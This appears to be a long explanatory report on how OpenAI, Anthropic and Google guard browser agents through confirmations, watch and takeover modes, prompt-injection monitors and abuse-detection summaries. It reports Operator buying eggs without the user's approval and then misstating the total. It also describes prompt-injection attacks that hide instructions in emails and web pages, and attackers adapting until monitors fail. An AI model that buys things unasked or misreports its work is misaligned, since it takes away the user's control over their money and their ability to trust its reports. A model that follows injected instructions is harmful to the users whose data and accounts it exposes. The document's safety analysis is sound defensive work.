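Webmail also gives the attacker a way to get data out. An agent tricked by a message into forwarding a password reset code can do so without leaving Gmail, so cutting off its access to the terminal, the user's stored memories and blocklisted sites wouldn't prevent it. The remaining protection would be the model's own resistance, a monitor or a user who noticed in time. Google later tried to reduce this kind of exposure in Chrome by limiting which sites an agent could read or act on during a task.

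OpenAI could have closed the gap by keeping the agent out of private accounts, and for a few weeks in 2026 it partly did so. When ChatGPT Work launched in July, its cloud browser worked only on public pages. According to that month's help page, OpenAI did not let it sign in to websites or complete payments, and a task stopped if it needed either. But a task could still combine public pages with a connected email account, for example to track a parcel, so the agent could handle private information and text written by strangers in the same task.

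OpenAI relaxed the limit on sign-ins in late August. Its current help page lists payments among the actions that need the user's confirmation but doesn't specify whether the agent still refuses bank transfers. By default, the agent now asks before it opens a new site, as MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* also found. Users can instead let ChatGPT check addresses and ask only about suspicious ones, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against.

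Per-site permissions go further than a blocklist by giving the user a chance to notice when a hidden instruction sends the agent to an attacker's website. That site will usually be new to the user, so the agent should ask before opening it, and the user may wonder why a parcel search needs an unfamiliar address. But permission for a webmail site covers the whole inbox, including messages from strangers.

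## When did a person have to confirm, watch or take over?

OpenAI relied partly on users to catch Operator's mistakes on the sites it allowed the agent to use, such as Gmail. Operator asked for confirmation before certain actions, paused on sensitive sites if the user stopped watching, and handed the browser to the user when a task needed a password or card number. ChatGPT agent later used the same controls.

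OpenAI trained the model to ask users to confirm actions or take over, so the model could fail to ask. Watch mode paused the agent automatically, but it could only check that a user was present.

### Confirmations

In a confirmation, the agent pauses to ask the user to approve an action. OpenAI trained Operator to ask before finalising anything that would "affect the state of the world", such as a purchase or an email.

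The copy of Operator's system prompt that Willison discussed required Operator to ask the user before the final step of any task involving purchases, deletions, changes to data, appointments, messages, account management or moving files. Operator did not have to ask before intermediate steps, such as adding an item to a cart.

When buying shoes, Operator asked the user nothing until just before it placed the order. This reduced interruptions, but by then Operator had already chosen the shop and the shoes, and the user might not know which alternatives it had passed over. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes asking at the end as the baseline in current agents and proposes a way to schedule checks earlier in a task. One error it considers is an agent failing to replace an out-of-stock item in a shopping cart.

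Operator asked for confirmation in the chat and waited for an answer. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks Operator to send an email requesting a password reset. Operator writes the email, leaves the draft open and asks, "Would you like me to send it?" In another, the user wants to delete all the emails under a Gmail label, and Operator selects them and asks whether to proceed. Both users had already requested the action, so the point of asking was to let them check details such as the recipient or which emails Operator had selected.

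OpenAI's launch materials don't describe any software that would block an order placed without the user's confirmation, so the confirmation requirement was less dependable than website blocking.

The system prompt also used confirmations to guard against prompt injection. Operator had to ignore instructions on the screen, but it had to confirm with the user before following instructions from emails or websites. These rules conflict slightly, since an agent that ignores an instruction has no reason to ask about it. In the survey email example, Operator followed the second rule and asked the user.

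### Watch mode

An agent can do harm between confirmations. When working in an inbox, it might open the wrong message and copy something private from it into a reply. For sites where mistakes could do more damage, OpenAI wanted the user to see the intermediate steps too.

OpenAI applied watch mode to "particularly sensitive sites, such as email or financial services". In this mode, Operator stopped when the user became inactive or left the page, and could resume once the user came back. Operator's system card includes an example warning to monitor mail.google.com because the site handles sensitive data. The warning includes a suggestion to enlarge the view of Operator's browser and two options, "Keep paused" and "Monitor task".

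OpenAI didn't specify how long a user had to be inactive before Operator stopped, or what counted as activity. Software can detect that a user has switched tabs much more easily than it can detect that their mind has wandered. Watch mode made it more likely that someone was available to stop the task, but it couldn't ensure that they would notice a problem, and even an attentive user might not react in time if Operator clicked the wrong button.

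### Takeover mode

OpenAI trained Operator to ask the user to take over for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs, and to hand back control when it got stuck. In this takeover mode, the user controlled the agent's browser directly. The user could also take over at any time.

To enter a password with ChatGPT agent, the user chose "Take over browser" from a menu, typed the password into the remote browser and returned control. According to OpenAI's help page, the agent then tried to continue from where it had stopped, but sometimes had to restart the run or ask the user to take over again.

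OpenAI said that Operator "does not collect or screenshot" what the user enters in takeover mode. It made a similar promise for ChatGPT agent, explaining that the model doesn't need passwords and that it is safer if the model never sees them. The agent's other screenshots stayed in the conversation history until the user deleted them, and OpenAI could then take up to 90 days to remove them from its systems. A password captured in a screenshot could therefore have remained on OpenAI's servers for a long time. Users could not check for themselves that passwords weren't captured, because the browser ran on OpenAI's computers.

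Takeover mode kept the user's password hidden from the model but didn't limit what the agent could do after login. Once the user returned control, the agent could read the account and use anything in it, including a saved payment card. Takeover mode also didn't protect users who typed their password into a fake login page that the agent had opened by mistake.

OpenAI has since changed how users sign in. In ChatGPT Work, they enter their details in a secure form that sends them directly to the remote browser. OpenAI says that the model can't see these details and that ChatGPT doesn't store them. Before the form appears, another model checks the request for signs of phishing, and the user can inspect the site's address and a preview of the form. Users can still take over when the agent gets stuck or when they ask to.

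### What the confirmation tests imply

In OpenAI's test of 100 typical tasks, the model without safeguards made 13 errors, five of which were hard to reverse or possibly severe. OpenAI reported that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. If that reduction applies equally to every kind of error, the model would make about 1.3 errors per 100 tasks, and about one of the hard-to-reverse or possibly severe kind per 200 tasks.

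This is a rough estimate. OpenAI didn't explain how it calculated the 90% reduction, or whether it gave severe errors more weight. Five errors in 100 tasks is also compatible with a true rate of 2% to 11%, so a 90% reduction could leave between 0.2 and 1.1 errors per 100 tasks.

Operator's recall was 92% in OpenAI's other test, which covered 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. That is an average of only about 30 tasks per category, and OpenAI didn't publish results by category. Recall may have differed widely between, for example, purchases and deletions.

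Most missed confirmations would do no harm, because Operator would usually be doing what the user wanted. But a regular user would encounter them often. If each miss is independent, Operator has about a 57% chance of failing to ask for confirmation at least once in ten actions that need it.

The two tests can be combined, with some assumptions. Suppose that all five serious errors happened at a step where Operator should have asked, which is plausible because the list in its system prompt covers messages, changes to data, appointments and purchases. Suppose also that it asked 92% of the time. The number of serious errors left per 100 tasks then depends on how many of them the user spots when asked:

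| Errors the user spots when asked | Serious errors left per 100 tasks |
|---|---|
| All | 0.4 |
| 80% | 1.3 |
| Half | 2.7 |

To reach OpenAI's 90% reduction through confirmations alone, users would have to spot about 98% of the errors put in front of them. That seems optimistic. Most people would notice if a draft email was addressed to the wrong person, but they could easily approve a medication reminder without checking the date.

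The calculation also assumes that Operator was equally likely to ask for approval whether or not it had made a mistake. A model that misunderstands a task may also fail to identify that the next step needs approval.

OpenAI reported a recall of 91.0% for ChatGPT agent, 90.8% for the original Operator and 92.1% for the o3 version. It cautioned that 91.0% was an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test. It didn't give a corrected figure or say whether the same problem affected Operator's scores, so differences of about a point between the products mean little.

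The agent did much better on actions that OpenAI considered critical. It asked for confirmation in 100.0% of cases that involved completing a financial transaction or editing permissions, such as who could open a shared document, and in 99.9% of cases that involved high-stakes messages. OpenAI didn't publish the number of cases behind these figures. It also manually tested eight tasks in which the agent might easily share sensitive data by mistake, and the agent passed all eight. With so few tasks, the true failure rate could still be up to about 30%.

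OpenAI's system cards don't report how often either agent asked unnecessary questions, although users who get too many may stop reading them.

### The $31 eggs

In February 2025, about two weeks after Operator's launch, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler described an unwanted purchase in *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). He had asked Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and logged in to grocery delivery services so it could search them.

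Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told Operator it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved on to Instacart. He walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

Operator bought a dozen eggs without asking Fowler whether to place the order. The eggs cost $13.19, and a tip and several fees, including $3 for priority service, brought the total to $31.43. Operator reported the purchase afterwards but gave the wrong total, $19.68.

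OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company said it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". It had also begun to tighten the confirmation requirements and improve how the system detects ambiguous situations in which the model should ask.

Confirmations were supposed to catch purchases like this. Asking Fowler to approve eggs for $31.43 would almost certainly have stopped it, since he wanted the cheapest eggs and hadn't asked Operator to buy any. He had typed in his own login, as OpenAI intended, but his card was already saved on the site, so Operator could pay without having him take over to enter the number. Operator also carried on after he left, so watch mode evidently didn't apply to Instacart.

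Fowler's purchase alone doesn't show how often Operator missed confirmations, but it is consistent with OpenAI's finding that Operator missed about eight in 100. OpenAI's use of "occasionally" also suggests that Fowler's case wasn't the only one. ChatGPT agent's 100.0% score on financial transactions in July suggests that OpenAI had made progress, though it didn't publish a comparable score for Operator.

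### Can people judge what they approve?

OpenAI's recall figures measure whether the agent asked for approval, but an approval is only useful if the user thinks about it. Critics of human oversight argue that people come to approve requests out of habit. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that the user has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is accurate and safe and what it might lead to, which is a lot of work for someone who delegated the task to save effort.

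*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have both identified this problem, often called approval fatigue, as a core vulnerability. It also cites work by Google DeepMind on possible attacks designed to wear users down with requests, or to show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file damage involving agents that work directly on a computer's files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on a mode that approved every action automatically, rather than answer what could be hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the user did get a prompt, but it showed a command without explaining how the command would affect their files. Some reports evidently involved both.

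These figures don't show how often approvals fail, because the sample contains only cases that went wrong. The question "Would you like me to send it?" beside a draft email is also easier to judge than a line of code. But most requests from both kinds of agent are fine, which gives users of both the same reason to stop paying attention.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a preliminary study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, found that participants could describe overseeing an agent less carefully but might not notice when they were doing it. If they don't notice, telling users to monitor the agent closely, as OpenAI did, may have limited effect.

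Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Operator's controls more directly in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. They built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern, a deceptive design such as a pre-ticked box that shares the user's data. They first let six agents work on the sites alone. Operator did best, avoiding the trick on 11 sites and stopping to ask the user on the other five.

Then 22 people each did eight of the tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator doing the other eight. They could pause a recording, let it continue to signal approval, or skip the task if they disagreed with what Operator was doing. On ten sites, people avoided the trick more often when overseeing Operator than when working alone. They avoided it less often on two sites, and everyone avoided it in both conditions on the remaining four. The paper reports 14 improvements, apparently including those four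 ties.

People overseeing Operator did worst on the same five sites where it had stopped to ask for help when working alone:

| Trick on the page | People working alone who avoided it | People overseeing Operator who avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted settings selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded options | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |
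| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20% | 33% |

On the other 11 sites, at least 90% of the people overseeing Operator avoided the trick. So Operator was right to turn to a person on the five hardest pages, but the person was often fooled too. Only about 11 people tried each task in each condition, so the fall from 40% to 25% could be due to one or two people. The low scores for disguised information and forced registration are harder to dismiss, because people did badly on both with or without an agent.

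Tang and colleagues found that watching an agent narrowed what people looked at. One participant hadn't seen any of the products that Operator passed over, explaining, "The AI agent clicked one for me." Thirteen of the 22 participants had to guess why Operator made its choices, which left them less attention for the page. Eight described switching between Operator's written plan and its live actions, which the interface showed side by side, and often missing actions.

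Participants almost always examined an action, such as placing an order, when a prompt asked them to confirm it. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people approve without looking. Sessions lasted about an hour, which is too short to form the habits of someone who uses an agent every day, and participants knew that researchers were observing them.

### What a pause can still prevent

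A confirmation can work even if the user is a poor judge of web pages, because many mistakes take no skill to spot. Users know what they asked for and roughly what it should cost. In another of Fowler's tests, Operator reported that it had found him an internet plan for $13 a month. He was paying $68, so this seemed too good, and he checked the browser and saw that the plan was $13 cheaper than his current one. Operator had missed the minus sign. If it had been about to switch his plan, a confirmation would have given him the same chance to catch the error.

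A pause also prevents an agent from spending money or sending messages while the user is away. If Operator had asked Fowler about the eggs while he was away from his computer, it would have had to wait for his answer. Pauses also make attacks harder, and OpenAI described confirmations, watch mode and refusals as "speed bumps for potential attackers". In OpenAI's prompt injection test, the one remaining case that it considered truly concerning was on a site where watch mode applied, and the separate monitor also caught it.

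The results from Tang and colleagues support this argument, but participants often avoided a trick without recognising it, because they ended the task as soon as Operator did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. They lost nothing by stopping in the study. A real user who wants a train ticket has more reason to let the agent continue.

Confirmations are therefore best at catching errors in details the user can see and already knows, such as a recipient or a price. They protect much less against hidden problems, such as a data-sharing box further up the page. The user may also depend on the agent's description, which can be wrong, as it was in the survey example.

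Tang and colleagues recommend that agents show which parts of a page they inspected, what alternatives they considered and which suspicious elements they noticed, without overwhelming the user with detail. Some of their participants wanted to be asked earlier. One suggested that the agent offer its top three choices and let the user decide.

More questions would also make the agents slower and more annoying. Futurism complained at launch that having to approve important steps undercut the idea of an agent acting on the user's behalf. It also quoted a Reddit user who was bothered that Operator "didn't ask for help when it clearly needed to". Both complaints can be fair, since an agent can ask too often about routine steps and still miss an important one. Fowler's column described the purchase Operator should have asked about, but he also considered its constant pauses for information one of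 its biggest limitations.

### How watch mode changed

OpenAI changed where users had to watch as it released new products:

| Product | Where the user had to watch | What happened if the user left |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | Sensitive sites, such as email and financial services | The task paused |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | The visual browser, from when it entered a sensitive context until the end of the task | The task paused |
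| ChatGPT Atlas, October 2025 | "Specific sensitive sites such as financial institutions" | The agent paused to make sure the user was watching |
| ChatGPT Work's cloud browser, 2026 | OpenAI's help page mentions no such rule | The task can continue |

OpenAI's examples of a sensitive context for ChatGPT agent were being logged in to an email or bank account. Once the agent entered such a context, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the task. Keeping the user present made sense because an agent that had opened an inbox might carry private information to the next site. But OpenAI described the rule only for the visual browser, so it apparently didn't apply if the agent read the same inbox through a connector.

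Watch mode also fitted awkwardly with some of the new product's features, which were most useful to someone who wasn't watching. Users could schedule tasks to repeat, such as a report every Monday morning, and OpenAI sent a notification to their phone when a task finished. OpenAI wrote at launch that it might revisit watch mode and would continue to "adjust the amount of oversight required from the user".

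In Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, agent mode could use sites where the user was already logged in. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) mentions requiring the user to watch only on "specific sensitive sites" and gives financial institutions as the example. OpenAI had named email for Operator but did not for Atlas, though the requirement may still have covered webmail.

Atlas users could also limit the agent by running it in logged-out mode, where it couldn't use existing cookies or get into their accounts without specific approval. This was probably the strongest user control, because a hijacked agent can't read an inbox it isn't logged in to, even if nobody is watching. The mode was no use for tasks that required an account, such as reordering groceries.

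Users could also hide individual sites from ChatGPT with a switch in the address bar, and parents could turn off agent mode. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, users could write custom instructions with "approval checkpoints", where the agent should stop and ask them. For example, a user could ask for approval before the agent chose a product, rather than only before it paid. These were instructions to the model, so it could presumably miss them, as Operator missed some of its built-in confirmations.

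OpenAI also barred the Atlas agent from running code in the browser, downloading files, installing extensions or opening other apps on the computer. These limits applied whether or not the user was watching. The company still warned that its safeguards wouldn't stop every attack, and advised people to use logged-out mode and monitor the agent.

OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026 and moved the browser's agent features into ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding agent (*Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*). In June, OpenAI still listed watch mode among the safeguards for ChatGPT agent, which it later withdrew too.

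Its replacement, ChatGPT Work, has almost the opposite rule. OpenAI says a task in the cloud browser can continue after users close their computer or turn off their phone. The task pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. OpenAI may still require users to watch on some sites, but its help page doesn't mention such a requirement, even though the browser can now work in logged-in accounts.

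OpenAI now relies more on asking the user just before a consequential action. ChatGPT Work should request confirmation before payments, bookings and other actions that are hard to reverse, even on a site the user has already allowed. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, when ChatGPT uses tools offered by a website, it explains what sensitive information it will send, where and why, and asks for approval immediately before sharing it.

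An explanation like that could help users who would otherwise approve a vague request. But it can't fully replace watch mode, because a user who answers from a phone an hour later hasn't seen the steps that led to the question. And if the agent fails to ask, as it did with Fowler's eggs, nobody may be at the screen to notice.

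## How did monitors look for attacks and misuse?

OpenAI and Anthropic also used monitors, separate models that can keep checking what an agent reads or does when the user isn't at the screen. Some monitors protect the user from hostile web pages. Others look for users who abuse the agent, for example to send spam.

A monitor that looks for hostile pages has to catch an attack before the agent acts. If a page tricks the agent into emailing a security code to an attacker, the attacker can use the code within seconds. Abuse by users often takes longer. A spammer may need to send hundreds of messages to make any money, so the company can gather evidence for several days before closing the account. The user gets the warning about a hostile page, while the company gets the warning about an abusive user.

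### Operator's prompt injection monitor

Operator's monitor checked the current screenshot for prompt injection. If it found something suspicious, Operator paused the task and warned the user, who could continue the task or keep it paused. When OpenAI moved Operator to its o3 model in May 2025, it left this monitor unchanged and described it as the "primary layer of defense" against prompt injection.

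For the launch, OpenAI tested the monitor on 77 attempted attacks from its red-teaming sessions. The monitor caught 76 of them, a recall of 99%. OpenAI considered the missed attack borderline, and it didn't work on Operator. The monitor's precision was 90%, which implies about eight false alarms. OpenAI had tuned it for high recall, a reasonable choice because a missed attack could lose the user an account, while a false alarm delays them by a few seconds.

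Because there were only 77 attempts, the true recall could be as low as about 93%, even for attacks of the same kind. The monitor also left the final decision to the user, who had to judge whether the warning was right.

### How often the monitor stopped for nothing

OpenAI counted 46 false alarms on 13,704 harmless screens, a rate of 0.34% per screen. The rate per task is higher because an agent looks at a new screen after almost every action. If false alarms are independent across screens, the chance of at least one in a task with *n* screens is 1 − (1 − 46/13,704)^*n*, which is about 15% for 50 screens and 49% for 200.

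In practice the screens in a task aren't independent. If a user asks Operator to summarise an article about prompt injection that quotes some attacks, the monitor might flag the article every time Operator scrolls. False alarms would bunch together, so fewer than 15% of 50-screen tasks would have any, but a few users would get several in a row.

How far a user should trust a warning depends on how common attacks are. The table extends the earlier example of one attack in 10,000 screens to other rates, using the 99% recall from OpenAI's test. The attack rates are all hypothetical, because OpenAI didn't publish how often Operator encountered real attacks.

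| Screens with an attack | Attacks caught per million screens | False alarms per million screens | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 3,320 | 75% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 3,350 | 23% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 3,360 | 3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 3,360 | 0.3% |

Attacks were probably rare on the real web, so most warnings there were probably false.

A warning that is right 3% of the time is still useful, because an attack is nearly 300 times more likely on the flagged screen than on an average one. That is worth a few seconds of the user's attention, but dozens of false warnings could add to approval fatigue.

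### Attacks the monitor hadn't seen

A company can change a separate monitor quickly, without retraining the agent. After testers found new attacks in one red-teaming session, OpenAI raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in a day. OpenAI ran Operator's browser itself, so it could give every user the improved monitor at once.

The same episode is a reason to doubt the 99%. Before the update, the monitor caught 79% of the attacks in the test, and OpenAI didn't say whether it held back any of the new attacks to test the updated version. If OpenAI tested the monitor on the same attacks it had used to improve it, the higher score mainly shows that OpenAI fixed the gaps it knew about. An attacker looks for gaps that OpenAI doesn't know about, and can keep rewording a message until one version works. For new attacks, 79% may be the better guide, though it comes from a single session.

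Operator's original model followed injected instructions in 23% of OpenAI's 31 test scenarios. If the monitor misses 1% of attacks, and its misses are unrelated to the model's, about one attack in 400 gets past both, compared with about one in 20 if the monitor misses 21%. More attacks could get through in practice, because a message that looks ordinary enough to get past the model may also get past the monitor.

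Anthropic's later tests show how little a monitor can add once an attacker adapts to it. In November 2025, Anthropic tested its Chrome extension against an automated attacker, which combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. These were the attack success rates:

| Model | No safeguards around the model | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
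| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The original safeguards stopped only about 5% to 22% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. They included classifiers and a step that steered Claude after a detection, so Claude may have followed some attacks even after the classifiers detected them. These weren't Operator's classifiers, so the results don't measure Operator's recall. But they show that a monitor can score well on a fixed set of attacks and still do badly against an attacker who keeps trying.

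The improved safeguards did much better, although Anthropic cautioned that even a 1% attack success rate was a meaningful risk. Repeated attempts can also defeat newer defences. In February 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface. VentureBeat reported that by the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

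Willison has argued that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because a motivated attacker will find whatever gets through. But he likes OpenAI's plans to identify and block new attacks quickly, since a company that runs the whole service can look for attack patterns across all its users. Blocking an attack quickly still doesn't help the first people it reaches.

OpenAI has become more sceptical of monitors that only check what an agent reads. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that these monitors usually miss fully developed attacks, because such attacks now resemble the lies that fraudsters tell people. In its example, an email appears to follow up on a meeting about a company restructuring. Among routine requests, the email asks for an employee's name and address and tells the reader's AI assistant to submit them to a "compliance validation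 system". In testing, the attack worked on ChatGPT half the time.

Nothing in that email is obviously an attack. A monitor would need to check whether the meeting took place and whether the company really uses such a system, and it can't do either from a screenshot.

OpenAI also added a system called Safe Url, which tries to detect when the agent would pass information from a conversation to a third party. It then either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the transfer and prompts the agent to find another way. Google also added a model to Chrome that checks the agent's actions. A check like this can work even if nobody recognised the original message as an attack, because the agent still has to send the stolen information to the attacker.

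OpenAI has also kept updating its monitors. For Atlas, it trained language models to act as attackers and find new prompt injections, then used records of the successful attacks to strengthen the agent and its monitoring, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*. This should shorten how long a new attack works, if OpenAI's models find it before real attackers do.

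### ChatGPT agent's unpublished figures

OpenAI published less about the monitors in ChatGPT agent than about those in Operator, although the new product could access more of a user's data. It wrote that it had "multiple automated monitors and filters" against prompt injection and could update them rapidly. It didn't publish their recall, precision or how often they interrupted harmless tasks.

Several cybersecurity organisations tested the agent's defences against injection before launch. OpenAI withheld details of the attacks and of the changes it made in response, "to avoid providing a roadmap for future attackers". This is a good reason to keep some things secret, because attackers could copy any published wording that the monitor had missed, or use its published instructions to write attacks that evade it.

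The risk of helping attackers is a much weaker reason to withhold a monitor's overall accuracy. An attacker who learns that a monitor catches 95% of attacks still doesn't know how to write one of the other 5%. A low figure might attract more attackers, but OpenAI had already published recall for Operator's monitor six months before ChatGPT agent's system card. That system card even included figures for another monitor, which screened for help with biological weapons in two stages. A fast classifier picked out anything about biology, with 96% recall. A reasoning model then assessed whether it was dangerous, with 84% recall on a deliberately difficult test set.

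The missing figures matter because the model, on its own, failed to resist a third of the attacks that required it to fetch sensitive information and pass it on. Users depended on the monitors and other safeguards to stop such attacks when the model didn't, and outsiders had no way to judge how many they would stop. Researchers can attack the finished product, but if an attack fails, they may not know whether the monitor caught it or the model resisted it.

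The gap also led VentureBeat to present the two recall figures for the biology monitor as if they described a general system for detecting suspicious content. A reader could easily have concluded that ChatGPT agent caught 96% of prompt injections, which OpenAI never claimed.

OpenAI could have allowed outside checking without helping attackers. It gave the UK government's AI Security Institute access to the biology monitor's reasoning and to OpenAI's policy text. The institute found seven attacks that worked broadly on early versions, and OpenAI patched them. For prompt injection, the outside testers could have published the overall detection rate and a false alarm rate while keeping the attacks secret.

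### Looking for abusive users

When Anthropic launched computer use, it announced new classifiers to identify when someone was using the feature and "whether harm is occurring". It gave no accuracy figures, didn't explain what counted as harm, and published almost nothing else about how it monitored the feature for abuse.

Anthropic later said that when a classifier flagged something, such as a user who seemed to be producing spam, the company could automatically add instructions to Claude's system prompt to steer its response. In a few kinds of case, it could stop Claude from responding at all. Anthropic may have used a similar method to nudge Claude away from social media before the 2024 election. It also listed penalties for accounts that broke its rules, ranging from a warning to removing computer use or banning the whole organisation.

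OpenAI also gave few details about how it monitored Operator. It used automated and human review to look for deception and fraud, and set rate limits to make large-scale abuse harder. It expanded its monitoring of API use to look for jailbreaks and suspicious patterns. It didn't publish how much abuse it caught.

Classifiers that look at one exchange at a time can miss misuse that is spread over many computer-use requests. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user might be testing the site or running a click farm, which generates fake clicks to defraud advertisers. A single click looks the same in both cases, and the fraud becomes visible only across hundreds of requests.

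A classifier also tends to find only the kinds of harm it was trained to find. Anthropic was releasing a new kind of product and didn't know how people would abuse it. There was far too much unflagged traffic for its staff to read through to find out, and reading it would have raised privacy concerns.

### Hierarchical summarization

Anthropic's solution was to have Claude summarise what people did with computer use, then summarise the summaries. It used this method, called hierarchical summarization, from launch alongside its classifiers, though it only published a description four months later. Sumers and colleagues explain how it works:

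1. A model summarises each interaction, including the screenshots, in a few hundred tokens (the chunks of text that language models process). The original can run to hundreds of thousands. The summary covers what the user seemed to want and any effects in the real world.
2. The model then reads up to hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. It describes the different types of use and any potential harm, and cites some of the original interactions as examples.
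3. The model also rates how harmful the use appears, following guidance with examples of harmful behaviour at each level. Anthropic uses the rating to decide which reports its staff should read.
4. A member of staff reads the report. If it does seem to show abuse, they check the cited interactions and a random sample of others, and can then warn or ban the user.

For a click farm, the first step might produce hundreds of summaries that each describe a click on an advertisement. None of them is alarming alone, but the second step considers them together. The citations in the report let a reviewer check its claims without reading through all of the user's activity.

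The fourth step also protects users from the model's mistakes. A company testing its own advertisements might produce a similar pattern of clicks, and a reviewer who opened the original requests could see that the clicks were legitimate. The random sample helps because the model chose the cited examples and may have picked ones that supported its conclusion.

Anthropic instructed the model to flag clearly harmful behaviour even if the guidance didn't mention it. At least once, the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the guidance hadn't explicitly covered. Apart from known red teaming, the most harmful behaviour Anthropic had seen in real use was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. These purchase attempts were more serious than spam, so they probably came from red teamers.

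The method also poses privacy risks. Screenshots can contain private messages and other people's details, and a short summary of someone's activity is much easier to read than the raw records. Anthropic applied the same access controls to the summaries as to the raw records, and only its Safeguards team used the system.

### How much abuse did it miss?

Anthropic's staff checked summaries of individual interactions, from both red teaming and real use, against the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether harm had occurred. These are good results, especially for spotting patterns. If eight out of 200 summaries are inaccurate, a click farm will still show up clearly in the other 192. A single dangerous purchase is easier to miss because it may appear in only one summary.

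The model could summarize a user's actions accurately and still rate abuse as harmless. Sumers and colleagues measured the precision and recall of the harm ratings against human reviewers' judgements and used the results to improve the instructions, but they didn't publish the figures. They also kept the exact summarization prompt secret to make it harder for users to manipulate the monitoring model.

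Anthropic concluded from its monitoring that its other protections were largely effective, because Claude regularly refused to break the rules and serious abuse was rare. That may be true, but Anthropic could count only the abuse that its monitoring detected. If the model rated a careful fraudster's account as harmless, staff would probably never have looked at it or counted the fraud. Anthropic could estimate how much the system missed by having red teamers misuse a set of accounts and counting how many were flagged. It did use red teaming to check the quality of its summaries, but it didn't report how many of the testers' accounts the system flagged.

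By August 2025, Anthropic was also using hierarchical summarization to look for harmful cyber activity. It described the method as a way to find influence operations, in which someone uses many automated posts to sway public opinion. Each post may look harmless by itself, as a single click from a click farm may.

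## How did Google's limits change from Project Mariner to Chrome?

Google's first safeguard for a browser agent let Project Mariner type, scroll and click only in the active tab, the one open in front of the user. Google dropped this rule within six months. By the end of 2025 it had designed different limits for agents in Chrome that depended much less on the user watching.

### One tab at a time

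Google let only "trusted testers" use Mariner when it announced the prototype in December 2024. Hassabis presented the active-tab rule and a final confirmation before certain sensitive actions, such as purchases, as ways of "keeping humans in the loop". Google was also training the model to rank the user's instructions above any it found in emails, documents or websites, though Hassabis described this as work in progress.

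Mariner could act only in the tab on display. MediaPost's *Google Tests Project Mariner, An AI Agent That Can Make Purchases* gives the example of a user with five open tabs. If one of the other four held a bank account, Mariner couldn't click on anything there. The user could see every action, read the agent's reasoning, and pause or stop it. The tab restriction had a similar purpose to OpenAI's watch mode, but it applied on every site.

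It didn't limit which sites Mariner could open in that tab. In one test, Google gave the agent a list of companies, and it searched for them and visited their websites to find contact details. If a malicious page had contained instructions to open the user's webmail, Mariner could presumably have followed them in the same tab. A user watching the tab would have seen this happen.

The rule also kept users from doing much else in the browser while Mariner worked. Google admitted that the agent was slow and not always accurate, so users who had to watch it place a grocery order might as well have placed the order themselves.

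In the announcement, Google reported that Mariner scored 83.5% on WebVoyager, a test of web tasks. It gave no figures for how often the agent resisted prompt injection or asked for confirmation when it was supposed to.

### Ten tasks in the cloud

In May 2025, Google moved Mariner to virtual machines in the cloud, where it could work on up to ten tasks at once. ITdaily's *Google Rolls out Project Mariner* explained that users could do other work in the meantime. Google therefore dropped the active-tab rule, since users could not watch ten browsers at once.

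Users could still open a live view of a task, replay its steps, pause it or take over. Google's *How to use Project Mariner* otherwise describes protections much like Operator's. Mariner was meant to ask the user before steps with significant consequences, such as accepting terms of service or completing a payment, and to recognise and refuse prohibited tasks. It might also ask the user to take over and enter a password or card details. When it needed the user, it paused and listed the task under "Needs attention".

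The move to virtual machines may have protected users more than any of these, because the cloud browser presumably started without the user's logins, unlike the browser that the 2024 extension ran in. But users could still sign in to sites there, and Google told them to supervise the agent closely when they did.

Google described its safety features as "supplementary measures" that might not always work and were no substitute for the user's "active oversight". That advice is honest, but it doesn't fit a product whose main new feature was running ten tasks at once, because a user could actively oversee only one important task, or perhaps two.

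Another new feature let users teach Mariner a task by recording themselves doing it and explaining it aloud. Mariner turned the recording into a list of steps that they could edit before running it. This let users check the plan earlier than a confirmation just before payment would, but only for tasks they had taught.

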